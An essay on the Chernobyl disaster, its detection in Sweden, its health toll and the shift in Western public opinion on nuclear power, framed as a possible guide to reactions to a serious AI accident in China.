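# Chernobyl as a foreign accident that made the West more cautious about nuclear power, and what it suggests about a Chinese AI accident

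## What happened at Chernobyl, and how did the West learn of it?

The Chernobyl disaster was the destruction of a Soviet nuclear reactor on 26 April 1986, about 130 km north of Kyiv in what is now Ukraine. It remains the worst nuclear power accident in history. Radioactive material drifted over much of Europe, and several Western countries became more cautious about their own nuclear plants, even though the accident had happened in a rival country and to a type of reactor that no Western country used. By contrast, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in 1957, the United States sped up its own space and missile programmes. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and a serious AI accident in China could lead other countries either to become more cautious or to speed up their own AI programmes.

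### The reactor

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. They do so more readily when slowed down by a material called the moderator. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. They lower the rods into the core to reduce the power and raise them to increase it.

In most Western reactors, ordinary water is both coolant and moderator, so if the water boils away, the reaction weakens. The RBMK, the Soviet type at Chernobyl, used water as the coolant but graphite as the moderator. Water in an RBMK therefore mostly hinders the reaction by absorbing neutrons. When it turns to steam, more neutrons reach the fuel and the power rises, which makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the "voids" being the steam bubbles. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*,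 a second effect outweighed this one at normal power, because hotter fuel reacts less. Below about a fifth of full power, the steam effect was stronger, and the reactor became prone to sudden surges.

The other difference was the containment, the strong sealed building around most Western reactors meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the UN's nuclear agency, describes separate enclosures around different parts of the RBMK. The one around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels. If more than two burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear open all the other channels. Many accounts simplify this and state that Chernobyl had no containment.

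### The night of 26 April

Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance on 25 April, and the plant planned to run a safety test during the shutdown. When a nuclear plant loses outside electricity, diesel generators power its cooling pumps, but the generators need time to start. The staff wanted to know whether the turbine could power the pumps in the meantime as it slowed down. They regarded the test as an electrical matter, and the test team and the reactor's operators did not properly work out together how it might affect the core.

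The reactor was at half power when the grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test until about 11 pm. When the operators resumed the shutdown, the power collapsed to around 30 megawatts of heat. They had planned for about 1,000, and full output was 3,200. By 1 am they had raised it to 200, but they had to withdraw most of the control rods to do so because xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. The reactor was now running in its unstable range with very few rods in place to stop a surge.

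The test began at 1:23 am. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it was driving pushed less water through the core, more of the water boiled, and the power began to rise. The emergency shutdown probably made things worse. Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, and as the fully raised rods started down, they pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. The power reached an estimated hundred times its normal maximum, the fuel broke up, and a steam explosion destroyed the core. A second explosion, possibly involving hydrogen, followed two or three seconds later. The explosions destroyed the roof and left the core open to the air.

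Firefighters had put out the fires in the buildings by 5 am, but by then the graphite was burning. Helicopter crews flew some 1,800 missions to drop about 5,000 tonnes of sand, clay, lead and other material on the reactor. Much of it missed, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the material may have trapped heat and so added to the later releases. The heavy release lasted ten days, and much smaller emissions continued for about ten more.

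The explanation of who was to blame has changed since 1986. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules, and the international experts there found this plausible. By 1992 the IAEA's advisers had heavily revised that account. The Soviet side had said that sustained running below 700 megawatts was forbidden, but no rule prohibited it. The flaw in the control rods had been discovered at an RBMK plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer then told the other plants about it and promised design changes, but made none. Both accounts involve carelessness, and both are compatible with the claim that the real fault lay in the Soviet system. But the West heard first about careless operators, and only later about a known defect that nobody had fixed.

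### Detection in Sweden

On 27 April the Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, a town of 49,000 people 3 km from the plant, but told other countries nothing about the accident. That day, rain fell on parts of Sweden while the wind blew from the south-east, and some of the country's automatic monitoring stations began to record rising radiation.

At about half past seven the next morning, a Monday, detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm detected radioactivity on an employee's shoes (Kyiv Post, *The discovery*). Managers suspected a leak at the plant and sent around 800 people away. *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986) reports that the monitors had stopped workers on their way in, and that the ground, cars and puddles outside were also radioactive, which pointed to a source elsewhere.

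Swedish scientists worked out the rest within a few hours, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 am. Soon a research centre 200 km down the coast reported abnormal readings, and colleagues in Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had them too. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air filters to detect nuclear weapons tests. Shortly after noon its analysts examined the latest filter from Stockholm and concluded from the proportions of different radioactive substances that a reactor had failed somewhere. The weather service traced the air back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 pm the Swedes had ruled out their own reactors and had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Air force jets took samples along the Baltic that afternoon, partly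 to exclude the remote chance that a nuclear-powered satellite had fallen out of orbit.

Time magazine described six hours of Soviet denials and silence in answer to Scandinavian questions. Then, at 9 pm, almost 68 hours after the explosions, a newsreader on Soviet television read a four-sentence statement. It acknowledged an accident and a damaged reactor, and mentioned help for those affected and a government commission, but did not mention radiation. Western governments had already learned of the accident from their own instruments. Suspicion had first fallen on a Western plant, which sent its staff away.

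### Where the fallout fell

Fallout is radioactive material that settles out of the air onto the ground, where it can get into grass, milk and food. Distance from Chernobyl mattered less than the weather, because rain washed the particles out of the passing cloud, so towns a few hours' drive apart could have very different levels. Sweden received about 5 per cent of all the long-lived caesium-137 from the reactor, according to *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden before and after the Chernobyl nuclear power plant accident*. The heaviest caesium deposits were around the towns of Gävle and Sundsvall, where the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection measured more than 100 times the average left by past weapons tests. The far north of the country got very little.

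Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* lists West Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Italy among the Western European countries most affected by the fallout, and France, Spain and Ireland among those less affected. The United States received almost no fallout. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) puts the contaminated area of Europe at more than 200,000 square kilometres. Anti-nuclear groups often say that 40 per cent of the continent was contaminated, a figure based on a much lower threshold for contamination.

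Most people in Western Europe experienced the accident through official advice and restrictions on daily life. Austrian and West German authorities advised parents to keep children indoors when it rained. West German officials closed playgrounds and swimming pools, several governments kept dairy cows off the grass, and many restricted food from Eastern Europe. Limits on radioactivity in food varied from place to place. Shops in Bavaria sold milk that the neighbouring state of Hesse would have taken off the market, and officials struggled to explain the difference.

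The doses were small. Over the following twenty years, the average European received about 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl, compared with roughly 20 from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays, according to *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018) by IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO).

### Deaths and illness

About thirty people died in the first months. According to UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, whose figures Japan's health ministry (MHLW) reproduces, doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 emergency workers, 28 of whom died within four months. Two other workers died of injuries. *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale, 2026), by an American physician who treated the victims in Moscow, gives a slightly higher count of 32.

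The one clear long-term effect on the wider population is thyroid cancer in people who were young at the time, many of whom drank milk that contained radioactive iodine. In 2005, WHO put the number at about 4,000 cases, and Gale now puts it at about 7,000. SBS's *Thyroid cancer link to Chernobyl radiation* reports UNSCEAR's finding that radiation caused about one in four of some 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015, or roughly 5,000. The disease is treatable, and by Gale's count fewer than ten of these patients had died.

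Nobody can count the deaths from other cancers, because any increase is too small to stand out among the cancers that people get anyway. Researchers multiply the estimated doses by a risk per unit of dose, which they take largely from studies of the survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Their estimates range from 4,000 to 93,000 deaths. The lowest comes from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Two others come from the cancer researcher Cardis and colleagues. The higher ones come from critics of nuclear power. NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, publicised one by the British scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, who did their study for the Greens in the European Parliament. The NZ Herald reported another from Greenpeace.

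| Who made the estimate | People it covers | Predicted deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, 2005 | 600,000 most exposed workers, evacuees and residents | up to about 4,000, early deaths included | WHO |
| Cardis and colleagues, 1996 | about 6 million, adding the other contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | 9,000 | IARC |
| Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | 570 million people in Europe, up to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) | IARC |
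| Fairlie and Sumner, 2006 | exposed people inside and outside the Soviet Union | 30,000 to 60,000 | NIRS |
| Greenpeace, 2006 | 2 billion people | 93,000 | NZ Herald |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the second column. If even the smallest dose carries some risk, a tiny risk across hundreds of millions of people adds up to thousands of deaths. Most radiation scientists accept that assumption, but some dispute it. The familiar figure of 4,000 leaves out almost everyone in Europe, so it is not an estimate of the whole toll. The Greenpeace figure has the weakest support, and IAEA experts dismissed it as an attempt to get accurate results from unsound science. The estimate of 16,000 is probably the best to use for Europe as a whole, as long as its wide range is quoted too. It amounts to about 0.01 per cent of expected cancer deaths, and IARC doubts that national statistics could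 ever show such a small increase.

### Western nuclear power before the accident

Western publics in May 1986 had none of these estimates, but they had opinions about the Soviet Union and nuclear power. Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for a little over a year and had met President Reagan in Geneva the previous November, at the first US-Soviet summit in six years. The two governments were still far apart on nuclear testing and US plans for missile defence, and the US bombing of Libya in mid-April had just soured relations again.

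Nuclear power was mainly a Western industry. In 1985, 294 of the world's 363 reactors were in democracies. For fifteen years, about 20 new reactors a year had come into service worldwide, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. But most of those had been decided on in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1986 attitudes toward nuclear power had changed.

Part of the reason was Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania where a stuck valve and confused operators led to the partial melting of a reactor core in March 1979. The containment held, and little radiation escaped. Renn found that American attitudes to nuclear power nevertheless became more critical and stayed that way. In West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia, confidence returned to its earlier level within a year. It rose above that level in West Germany, which Renn attributed to the crisis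 in Iran that year. Spain and Italy, where many people had not yet made up their minds, remained more sceptical.

Economic problems had hurt nuclear power in the United States at least as much. Reactors had become very expensive to build, and electricity use was growing far more slowly than planners had expected. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but average use that year turned out to equal the output of about 500. When Unit 4 exploded, American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973.

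## What makes a foreign shock look like strength, hostility or carelessness?

Sputnik and Chernobyl were both Soviet events that surprised the West and involved technology Western countries were also developing, yet the West reacted to them in opposite ways. Physical harm alone cannot explain how people react to such events, since Sputnik hurt nobody and still alarmed Washington. Their reactions also depend heavily on what they infer from the event.

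A capability shock is an event that shows a rival can do something others did not think it could do. People infer that the rival is stronger than they believed. An aggression shock is an event that people see as deliberate harm by a rival, as Americans saw the attacks of 11 September 2001. They infer that somebody wants to hurt them and may try again. A recklessness shock is an event that people see as harm caused by a rival's carelessness with a dangerous technology. It may lower their opinion of the rival, but it can also lower their opinion of the technology, and if their own country uses that technology, they have reason to worry about its safety at home.

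Whether an event counts as aggression or recklessness depends on attribution, which is the judgement of who caused it and whether they meant to cause it. That judgement can change as evidence comes in, and governments have sometimes mistaken an accident for a hostile act.

### Capability and intent

Defence analysts commonly treat a threat as capability multiplied by intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the formula to an article that the American political scientist J. David Singer published in March 1958, five months after Sputnik. Singer's version was "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Both quantities are estimates, so imaginary weapons or hostility count as much as the real thing if people believe in them.

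Because Singer multiplied capability by hostile intent, the threat disappears when either falls to zero. An unarmed country is no threat however much it hates its neighbours, and neither is a friendly country with a large arsenal. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted to reduce capability by transferring weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat vanished because the hostile intent ended when the Soviet Union fell, not because anyone had removed the capability.

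It also follows that a gain in capability raises the perceived threat more when the rival already seems hostile. A British satellite in 1957 would probably have impressed Americans without frightening them. Suppose observers learn that a country's capability is 4 rather than 2 on some arbitrary scale. If they put its intent to do harm at 0.1, the perceived threat rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If they put it at 0.9, the threat rises from 1.8 to 3.6, an increase nine times as large.

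In practice the two estimates affect each other. Singer (1970), in *Tensions, Political Settlement and Disarmament*, thought it hard to deny that arms and international tensions influence each other, but much harder to work out which comes first. A rival's new weapon can make its intentions look worse, and a weapon built in reply can look just as bad to the rival.

Sputnik fits the formula well. The satellite went up on 4 October 1957, weighed 84 kg and did little more than send out radio beeps. American strategists worried about the rocket, because the Soviet Union had announced a few weeks earlier that it had tested an intercontinental missile. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, later explained the alarm in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces. Nobody doubted that American bombers could do enormous damage to the Soviet Union, but they stood on a few airfields,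 and a surprise attack might destroy them before they took off. Americans therefore raised their estimate of Soviet capability when they already thought the Soviet Union very hostile. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and a military research agency, ARPA, and Congress had voted money for science teaching. The launch made Americans want better rockets, and it gave them no new reason to think their own were dangerous.

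The formula explains the reaction to Chernobyl much less well. The explosion revealed no new Soviet power and may have lowered Western estimates of Soviet competence, and hardly anyone thought it was deliberate. According to the formula, the perceived threat should have stayed the same or fallen, but parents in West Germany kept their children out of the rain because they feared fallout.

In *Building from the Brain*, Landau-Wells (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "threat". It can be anything a person perceives as dangerous, or a statement that someone intends to do harm. Chernobyl was a threat only in the broader sense. The distinction seems to affect how people react. Landau-Wells analysed fifteen meta-analyses covering more than 500 brain-imaging studies and 11,000 people, and concluded that the brain handles the two kinds of threat differently. The brain activity involved in reasoning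 about people who intend harm is associated with distorted perceptions of the harm's size and a stronger desire for blame and punishment. Scans of individuals are weak evidence about governments, but they fit the common observation that people want retaliation after an attack and an inquiry after an accident.

### Blaming the rival or the technology

People who accept that an event was an accident still have to decide what caused it. In *The processes of causal attribution*, the American social psychologist Harold Kelley (1973) likened ordinary people to scientists, who look for whatever varies with the effect they want to explain. People do this using three kinds of information, which he called consensus, distinctiveness and consistency.

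Suppose a diner sends back a bowl of soup. People blame the soup if other diners send it back too (high consensus), she accepts other dishes (high distinctiveness) and she has rejected this soup on other days (high consistency). They blame her if nobody else complains and she complains about everything, every time. They blame the circumstances, perhaps a bad night in the kitchen, if she seldom complains, has enjoyed this soup before and is the only one complaining now.

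With the Soviet Union as the diner and nuclear power as the soup, the rules work like this:

| What people believe | Points to the Soviet Union | Points to nuclear power | Points to circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: have other countries had serious reactor accidents? | No | Yes | No |
| Distinctiveness: does the Soviet Union run its other dangerous industries safely? | No | Yes | Yes |
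| Consistency: do Soviet reactors fail repeatedly? | Yes | Yes | No |

In 1986 the answers supported different explanations. Three Mile Island was a reason to think that reactors failed in other countries too (consensus), and so to blame nuclear power. But many Westerners thought Soviet industry was shoddy in general, which was a reason to blame the Soviet Union instead. Few of them knew how other Soviet reactors had performed.

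A rare accident also provides too few observations for these rules to work properly. Kelley proposed separately that people who have only one event to go on rely on what they already believe about the causes of such events, and give less weight to any one cause when another is plausible. Westerners who already believed the Soviets were incompetent could explain Chernobyl that way, and so had less need to blame nuclear power.

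In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) gave people sixteen short reports of somebody else's emotion, accomplishment, opinion or action, each with high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, and asked what had caused the response. Their answers broadly followed Kelley's rules, but consensus influenced them least. In *A closer examination of causal inference*, Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975) found that people expect this information to come in standard patterns, and use the patterns to fill in what they do not know. If people judge nations in the same way, Three Mile Island would have carried less weight in 1986 than it deserved as evidence that accidents also happened elsewhere, and one striking fact, such as the Soviet silence, could have persuaded people that the whole problem was Soviet. But judging a stranger from a one-line report is very different from judging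 a superpower whose fallout is contaminating the milk supply.

A deeper difficulty with consensus is that the answer depends on how people describe the accident. One description of Chernobyl is that operators who did not understand the state of their reactor made mistakes and wrecked its core, which had also happened in Pennsylvania seven years earlier. Another, equally true, is that a Soviet reactor with a dangerous design fault, and no strong building enclosing all of it, exploded and burned for days. Most Western plants could not have had that accident. Kelley's rules give opposite results for the two descriptions and don't specify which one to use.

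### From accident to political agenda

The rules also leave out how strongly people react. In *Perception of risk* (1987), published a year after Chernobyl, the American psychologist Paul Slovic argued that an accident's effect depends partly on what it suggests about the future. A train crash can kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have huge social consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it led to tighter rules, stronger public opposition and very large costs for the whole nuclear industry.

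Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and found that two factors accounted for much of the variation. One was dread, which was high for hazards seen as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, which was high for new and invisible ones. Nuclear power scored high on both, and accidents with such a technology give the strongest signals. This helps to explain why a reactor accident abroad could frighten people who had received tiny doses. But someone in Stockholm could take Chernobyl as a sign that Soviet reactors would fail again or that reactors in general would, and only the second bears on Swedish policy.

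Public fear does not always lead to new laws. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that makes the public and politicians pay attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Because officials learn of the event no earlier than the public, they cannot easily control how it is described. Groups that already wanted change can use it to gain attention and members, while their opponents try to play it down.

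*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a 2019 survey that Birkland wrote with Schwaeble, says such events open a "window of opportunity" for policy change, though they work differently at different times and in different fields. Birkland's own cases were mostly disasters inside the United States, so applying the idea to a foreign accident extends it. Chernobyl fits the definition best in the parts of Europe where fallout reached farms and playgrounds, and where voters learned of it about as soon as ministers did. On this theory, it should have affected American politics less, because the United States received almost no fallout.

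### The "it could happen here" condition

Taken together, these theories suggest when a rival's accident will lead to caution, meaning limits, delays or safety duties that a country places on its own use of a technology. People must believe that the harm was unintended and serious. They must also trace at least part of the cause to something their own country shares. One could write this in the same form as Singer's equation:

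perceived risk at home = estimated harm × estimated chance of a similar accident at home

Chernobyl showed how bad a reactor accident could be, so people almost everywhere raised their estimate of the harm one could do. How likely they think an accident is at home depends on what they blame for Chernobyl. People who blame nuclear power, or the ordinary human errors that occur in any control room, will think it more likely. Those who blame only the Soviet Union will still put the chance near zero, so even a terrible accident abroad will add little to the risk they see at home. They will probably respond with contempt for the rival or complacency about their own plants, and may even become more confident in Western engineering.

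Such confidence is sometimes justified. Western plants did not share the flaw in the RBMK's control rods. But the poor coordination between the test team and the operators could occur at any plant, and a country that blames its rival for everything will overlook that risk. If it instead blames the whole technology, it may give up safe reactors because of a fault they never had.

People's demands also depend on what they think they share with the country that had the accident. Those who distrust nuclear power as a whole will want to close plants. Those who worry about human error are more likely to want better training, and those who think their own officials would also have kept quiet will want faster public warnings.

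People easily confuse the belief that an accident could happen in their country with the belief that a foreign accident could affect it. Fallout from Chernobyl showed Swedes that a Soviet accident could contaminate Swedish pastures, a conclusion that a country without reactors could also draw. That is a good reason to build more monitoring stations, stock iodine tablets and press Moscow to repair its reactors, but not to restrict Swedish ones. People become more cautious about their own reactors when they believe that the causes of the foreign accident could also produce one at home, and they can believe this without having received any fallout.

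### One plume, three explanations

To isolate the effect of the explanation, we can imagine that the plume of April 1986 had reached Sweden with the same doses but a different origin, although the physics would not quite allow this.

| Theory | New Soviet weapon test | Soviet attack | Soviet reactor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer: perceived threat | Rises, because Soviet weapons look stronger | Rises steeply, because the intent to harm looks certain | Stays the same or falls |
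| Kelley: where the blame goes | The Soviet government | The Soviet government | The Soviet Union, nuclear power or both |
| Slovic: what people expect next | More tests and better weapons | More attacks | More reactor accidents, perhaps in Sweden |
| Birkland: what politicians take up | Defence and arms control | Defence and retaliation | Nuclear safety |

Unlike an attack or a weapon test, a reactor accident abroad gives Swedes a reason to ask whether their own reactors are safe. After an attack, the Forsmark plant would matter mainly as a possible target, and after a weapon test it would hardly matter.

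Real events would be less tidy than the table. The Soviet Union had promised in a 1963 treaty not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so if it had done so in 1986, Sweden would have thought it more hostile as well as more capable. Weapons tests can also lead to caution. Public fear of fallout in the 1950s helped bring about that treaty, in which the nuclear powers that signed limited their own testing. A capability shock that also makes people ill can therefore make a country more cautious about the technology as well as more wary of its rival.

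The managers at Forsmark, who at first suspected their own plant, needed no persuading that it could happen in Sweden.

### Do events determine how people read them?

A critic could object that this gives too much weight to events. Most people cannot judge a rocket or a reactor for themselves, so they learn what an event means from politicians, journalists and campaigners who already had opinions. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower tried to calm the country, while critics who already thought his military effort too weak presented the launch as an emergency. Anti-nuclear groups had similar reasons to present Chernobyl as a failure of nuclear power, and the nuclear industry had reason to call it a Soviet failure. On this view, the winners of a political argument label a shock as strength, hostility or carelessness afterwards.

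Much of this is right, and it fits Birkland's theory, in which organised groups must turn attention to an event into policy. But the evidence limits how those groups can describe the event. Once Swedish scientists had traced the radioactivity to a Soviet reactor, a politician who called the plume an attack would have had to explain why the Soviet Union had also contaminated its own territory. The evidence ruled out aggression, and the accident showed no new Soviet strength.

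Chernobyl did not settle whether the carelessness was peculiar to the Soviet Union. The accident involved both a Soviet design fault and familiar kinds of human error, so the nuclear industry and its opponents could each argue from facts. Political argument probably had its largest effect on whether people believed that such an accident could happen in their own country.

The objection can also be tested. If advocates alone decided how people interpreted events, reactions to Chernobyl should have depended on the strength of each country's anti-nuclear movement and little on the accident itself. If the accident also mattered, opinion should have moved in the same direction even in countries with very different politics, though by different amounts. Advocates should also have more influence when the facts take longer to establish. If the Swedes had needed six months instead of a few hours to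 identify the source of the radiation, people who wanted to call it an attack could have done so all that time without being proved wrong.

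## How far did Western opinion turn against nuclear power?

Opposition to nuclear power rose after Chernobyl in every Western country polled both before and after the accident. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls from eleven countries. Opposition rose by about 30 percentage points in Finland and Greece, by 12 in France and by 6 in the United States. A year later it had fallen in all eleven, but was still above its old level everywhere. These countries had very different politics and anti-nuclear movements, so the rise in all of them suggests that the accident itself changed people's minds.

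### The polls of 1986

The changes in opinion are best documented in West Germany, Britain and the United States. The table combines figures from Renn, from Hohenemser and Renn, and from the American polling company Gallup.

| Country | What people were asked | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | For or against the national nuclear programme | 52% for, 46% against (1982) | 29% for, 69% against (shortly after the accident) | Renn |
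| Britain | More nuclear power, or no new stations or closure | 34% more, 53% no new stations or closure (March 1986) | 18% and 75% (May 1986) | Renn |
| United States | For or against nuclear power | 43% against (before the accident) | 49% against (May 1986) | Hohenemser and Renn |
| United States | For or against a nuclear plant in their own area | 60% against (April 1979) | 73% against (June 1986) | Gallup |

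Only the British polls come close to isolating Chernobyl's effect, because they were two months apart and the accident fell between them. The German polls were four years apart, so the 23-point fall in support includes any drift in German opinion before April 1986. The American figures on local plants are even harder to interpret. Opposition to a plant in the respondent's area rose from 45 per cent in 1976 to 73 per cent, but more than half of that rise had already happened by April 1979, days after Three Mile Island.

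Even the British figures depend on the choice of poll. Hohenemser and Renn put British opposition before the accident at 65 per cent, which is 12 points higher than in Renn's own review, a difference twice the size of the shift in American opinion.

Many of the survey questions also grouped people who wanted no new reactors with people who wanted to shut existing ones. The British 75 per cent includes both groups, as does the more than 70 per cent in a West German survey who favoured banning nuclear energy or at least freezing it. Renn thought most people would accept keeping existing plants while experts reviewed their safety. So people who turned against nuclear power often opposed only new reactors.

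Verplanken's *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* reports on a Dutch study that questioned the same people two months before the accident and three times afterwards. Their attitudes were more hostile one month after the accident and had softened five months later. Because the study followed individuals, which separate polls do not, it is better evidence that people changed their minds than any of the figures in the table, although it covers only one country.

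Gallup also asked Americans whether nuclear plants should cut back their operations until stricter regulations were in place. The share who agreed rose from 40 per cent in 1976 to 66 per cent after Three Mile Island, fell to 55 per cent by 1980 and returned to 66 per cent after Chernobyl, so support was as high after a Soviet accident as after one in Pennsylvania.

British politicians noticed the change too. In the summer of 1986, a House of Commons committee concluded that the public would have far more say over nuclear power than it usually has over scientific matters (quoted in Park, *Public confidence in nuclear power*).

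### Fallout

Hohenemser and Renn compared the rise in opposition in each country with the average radiation dose its people could expect from Chernobyl over fifty years. The correlation was 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later, where 1 means opposition rose exactly in line with the dose and 0 means the two were unrelated. They concluded that the public had reacted in a surprisingly rational way.

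The correlation is based on about ten countries, and some of them don't fit it well. Greeks received about half the average dose of West Germans, yet Greece had one of the largest shifts in opinion. Swedes received slightly more than West Germans, but opposition in Sweden rose by only about as much as in France.

Nobody can feel radiation at these levels, so it is also unclear how the dose could have affected opinion. People learned about it from journalists and from official restrictions. A ban on local milk gives parents reason to worry even if they know nothing about doses. By its own estimate, Austria halved the dose its people would have received in the first year, largely by controlling food, while France averted almost none. Opposition tended to rise more in the countries that averted more of the dose, though this correlation was weaker, at 0.48. Hohenemser and Renn could not tell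 whether restrictions alarmed the public, an alarmed public demanded restrictions, or fallout caused both.

West Germans' fear for their own health explains little of their reaction. In a survey of 1,965 West Germans that Renn describes, only 15 per cent were convinced that the fallout would harm them, 46 per cent thought it would not, and the rest were unsure. Yet more than 70 per cent in the same survey wanted a ban or a freeze, including many who saw no danger to themselves. Renn suggests that contradictory advice left people angry and confused, and that they directed some of this at their own country's nuclear industry.

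### How settled opinion already was

Renn's second explanation is what he calls the inoculation effect. Bad news is less likely to change the minds of people who have already committed to an opinion. People without an opinion may use the news to choose a side, and then stick to it.

He had developed the idea from polls taken after Three Mile Island, which suggested three kinds of reaction. Undecided people turned against nuclear power and stayed against it. Some supporters wavered, but returned to their old view if the accident did not seem to affect them personally. Existing opponents became more certain. A country with many undecided people should therefore see a large and lasting rise in opposition, while much of the rise should fade in a country where most people have made up their minds.

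In the polls, opinion broadly recovered more where fewer people had been undecided before Chernobyl. In Greece and Yugoslavia, up to 30 per cent had answered "don't know" when asked about nuclear power, and both countries had very large shifts. Opposition in Yugoslavia rose from 42 to 78 per cent within three months and was still 24 points above its old level after a year. In the United States, Britain, West Germany and Finland, fewer than about 5 per cent had been undecided, and opinion recovered more. Even so, opposition in Finland initially rose by about 30 points. Settled opinions seem to have helped people return to their earlier views without doing much to prevent the initial shift.

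Renn (1990) combined the two explanations in *Public responses to the Chernobyl accident*, arguing that the effect on opinion was larger and lasted longer where more fallout fell and where more people had been indifferent before the accident.

Political views also mattered. *Nuclear attitudes after chernobyl* (Eiser, Hannover and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 840 university students in Australia, England, France, West Germany and the Netherlands in the months after the accident. The students' reactions to Chernobyl were closely tied to their views on the nuclear questions their own countries were already debating, and those on the right were more favourable to nuclear power. Students who said they had followed the news closely and been frightened by it were also less inclined to avoid difficult decisions. Students are not typical citizens, and a survey taken only after the accident cannot show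 whether Chernobyl changed their views or their views influenced how they saw Chernobyl, though both probably happened.

### Trust in officials, and the French exception

A third possible explanation is that people turned against nuclear power because they stopped believing the officials in charge of it. Surveys in West Germany and the United States had found that people who trust public institutions are more favourable to nuclear power. In Italy, public concern peaked when people learned that the agency licensing nuclear plants was also responsible for public safety.

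Comparisons between countries give this explanation much less support. Even after the contradictory advice, around 60 per cent of West Germans found their federal government and other official bodies at least partly trustworthy. In France, polls found that 70 per cent or more distrusted the government, and 63 per cent believed it was withholding information and not telling the truth about the accident. If distrust had been decisive, French opinion should have moved further than German opinion, but it moved much less.

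The other two explanations fit France better. The average French radiation dose was about a quarter of the West German one, and most French people already had firm opinions about nuclear power, which supplied about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. The French authorities also imposed few restrictions, perhaps to avoid making people nervous about French reactors. Believing that their government was lying about Soviet fallout evidently did not stop the French from wanting nuclear electricity.

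The official silence may still have turned some people against nuclear power. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power* (2010) reports that French support was about the same in 2007, at 47 per cent, as in 1994, but that a growing number of undecided people had become opponents.

### Did people think it could happen at home?

The evidence from 1986 on whether people expected a similar accident at home is thin. In an NBC News poll published on 2 May, about 70 per cent of Americans were convinced that one could happen in the United States. In a West German survey, 25 out of 100 respondents thought that the average German reactor was as likely to have an accident as a Soviet one like Chernobyl, and another three thought it only slightly less likely.

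The two results are hard to compare because the questions were very different. Someone who believes that American reactors are a hundred times safer than Soviet ones can still agree that an accident "could" happen. The German question was much harder to agree with. The German result also shows that people could want fewer reactors without thinking their own were as bad as the Soviet Union's, since far more than a quarter of West Germans favoured a ban or a freeze. For many, it was apparently enough that an accident was possible and that they had seen how bad one could be.

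Although 70 per cent of Americans thought such an accident could happen at home, opposition rose by only 6 points, most likely because of Three Mile Island seven years earlier. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that in three national polls soon after that accident, between 50 and 75 per cent of Americans refused to dismiss it as a freak event. In a poll around Washington, D.C., about half thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. Many Americans therefore already believed that a serious accident could happen at home, and Chernobyl could add little to that belief. The very small amount of fallout that reached the United States probably also limited the rise in opposition.

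American scientists were much less worried. Shortly before Chernobyl, 1,000 scientists and engineers in a poll endorsed the safety of American plants by about six to one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose `expert' views on nuclear power?* A year after the accident, 72 per cent of scientists in another survey still rated plant safety highly, according to Bisconti (2021), *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl*. Bisconti is a pollster for the nuclear industry, and neither survey shows how individual scientists reacted. But the results fit the idea that people who knew how Western reactors differed from the RBMK were more likely to treat Chernobyl as a Soviet problem.

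Some of the public came to see it that way too. Ten years after the accident, Sjoberg (1996) found in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* that Swedes worried more about nuclear power in eastern Europe than about any other radiation risk. Spaniards rated that risk just as highly, although they lived much further away.

### How long did it last?

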